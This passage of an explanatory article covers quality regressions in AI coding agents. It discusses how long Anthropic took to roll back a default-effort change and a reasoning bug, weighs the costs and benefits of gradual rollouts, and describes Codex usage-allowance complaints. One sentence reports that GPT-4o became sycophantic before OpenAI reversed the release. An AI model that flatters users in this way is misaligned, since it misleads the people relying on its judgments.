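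Rolling back a change ends a decline in quality, but the company first has to detect the decline and identify its cause. Anthropic could have restored the old default effort at any time, but took 34 days because it still thought the change was right. With the reasoning bug, it didn't know which change to undo. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI knew which release to undo and reversed it within days.

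### The cost of caution

Slow rollouts delay good changes. Lower effort made Claude Code faster for most tasks, and some people probably preferred it. If a fix has to spend three days with a small group of users, everyone else has the fault for three more days. With a new version almost every day, several changes would also be partly rolled out at once.

An example with invented numbers shows roughly when delaying an update is worthwhile. Suppose a typical update saves a user one minute per task, but one in 20 has a hidden fault that adds ten minutes per task for the 30 days before anyone finds it. For someone who does one task a day, a three-day delay gives up about 3 minutes of savings. Releasing at once loses an average of 0.05 × 10 × 30, or 15 minutes, to hidden faults. The delay saves time overall if it catches more than a fifth of such faults. A change that could not plausibly affect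 quality, such as a new colour for a button, would not justify the wait.

Gradual rollout can also make repairs faster. If complaints come mostly from the 5% of users who have a new version, engineers know on the first day to look at that version. In March and April, Anthropic spent weeks working out that the decline in quality had three causes. Engineers can return to the previous version with little delay because people have already used it, whereas new code written to fix a fault can introduce others.

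*Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (Help Net Security, 2026) offers some evidence that a team can work both quickly and carefully. It describes a two-week project in August 2026 in which Anthropic engineers made the Claude website and desktop app about three times faster. Claude wrote the changes and people approved every one. The team put risky changes behind nearly 200 feature flags, gave the riskiest to employees first, and reported no rollbacks or incidents that affected customers.

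The example applies only partly to the quality of an agent's work. Engineers could measure speed by counting processor instructions, which gives nearly the same answer every time, and automatically reject any change that raised the count. No measure of whether an agent writes good code is as precise, so a similar project on the instructions given to Claude Code would need much longer comparisons.

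### Defaults and allowances since May 2026

Anthropic has since made medium effort a default again, this time for developers who build on Opus 5.5. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5*, the company's tests found that the model matches or beats Opus 5 at high effort on coding and knowledge work. That is a stronger justification than in March, when the company expected a small loss. But applications that never set the effort level now run at medium even if their code hasn't changed. Their developers should test them again, because Anthropic's average results may not hold for their tasks.

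OpenAI has had trouble with Codex allowances running out too fast. *Codexで使用制限にすぐ到達する問題 OpenAIが緊急調査* (2026), from the Japanese news site ASCII.jp, reports that a member of the Codex team said on 28 June 2026 that the team was searching its logs for the cause. OpenAI later blamed limits it had mistakenly applied to some accounts. Similar complaints returned in late October. In ASCII.jp's *ChatGPTの利用枠が“異常な速さ”で減る？*, one user of a related OpenAI agent, which shares its allowance with Codex, reports using up a full allowance in 4 minutes 21 seconds. ASCII.jp found no statement from OpenAI about the new complaints and no clear cause.

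These reports don't show that Codex writes worse code. But the Claude Code users whose allowances ran out too quickly in April were probably seeing a side effect of the bug that made the agent forget its reasoning. A developer that gets complaints about allowances should therefore check the quality of the work in the affected sessions as well as the billing.
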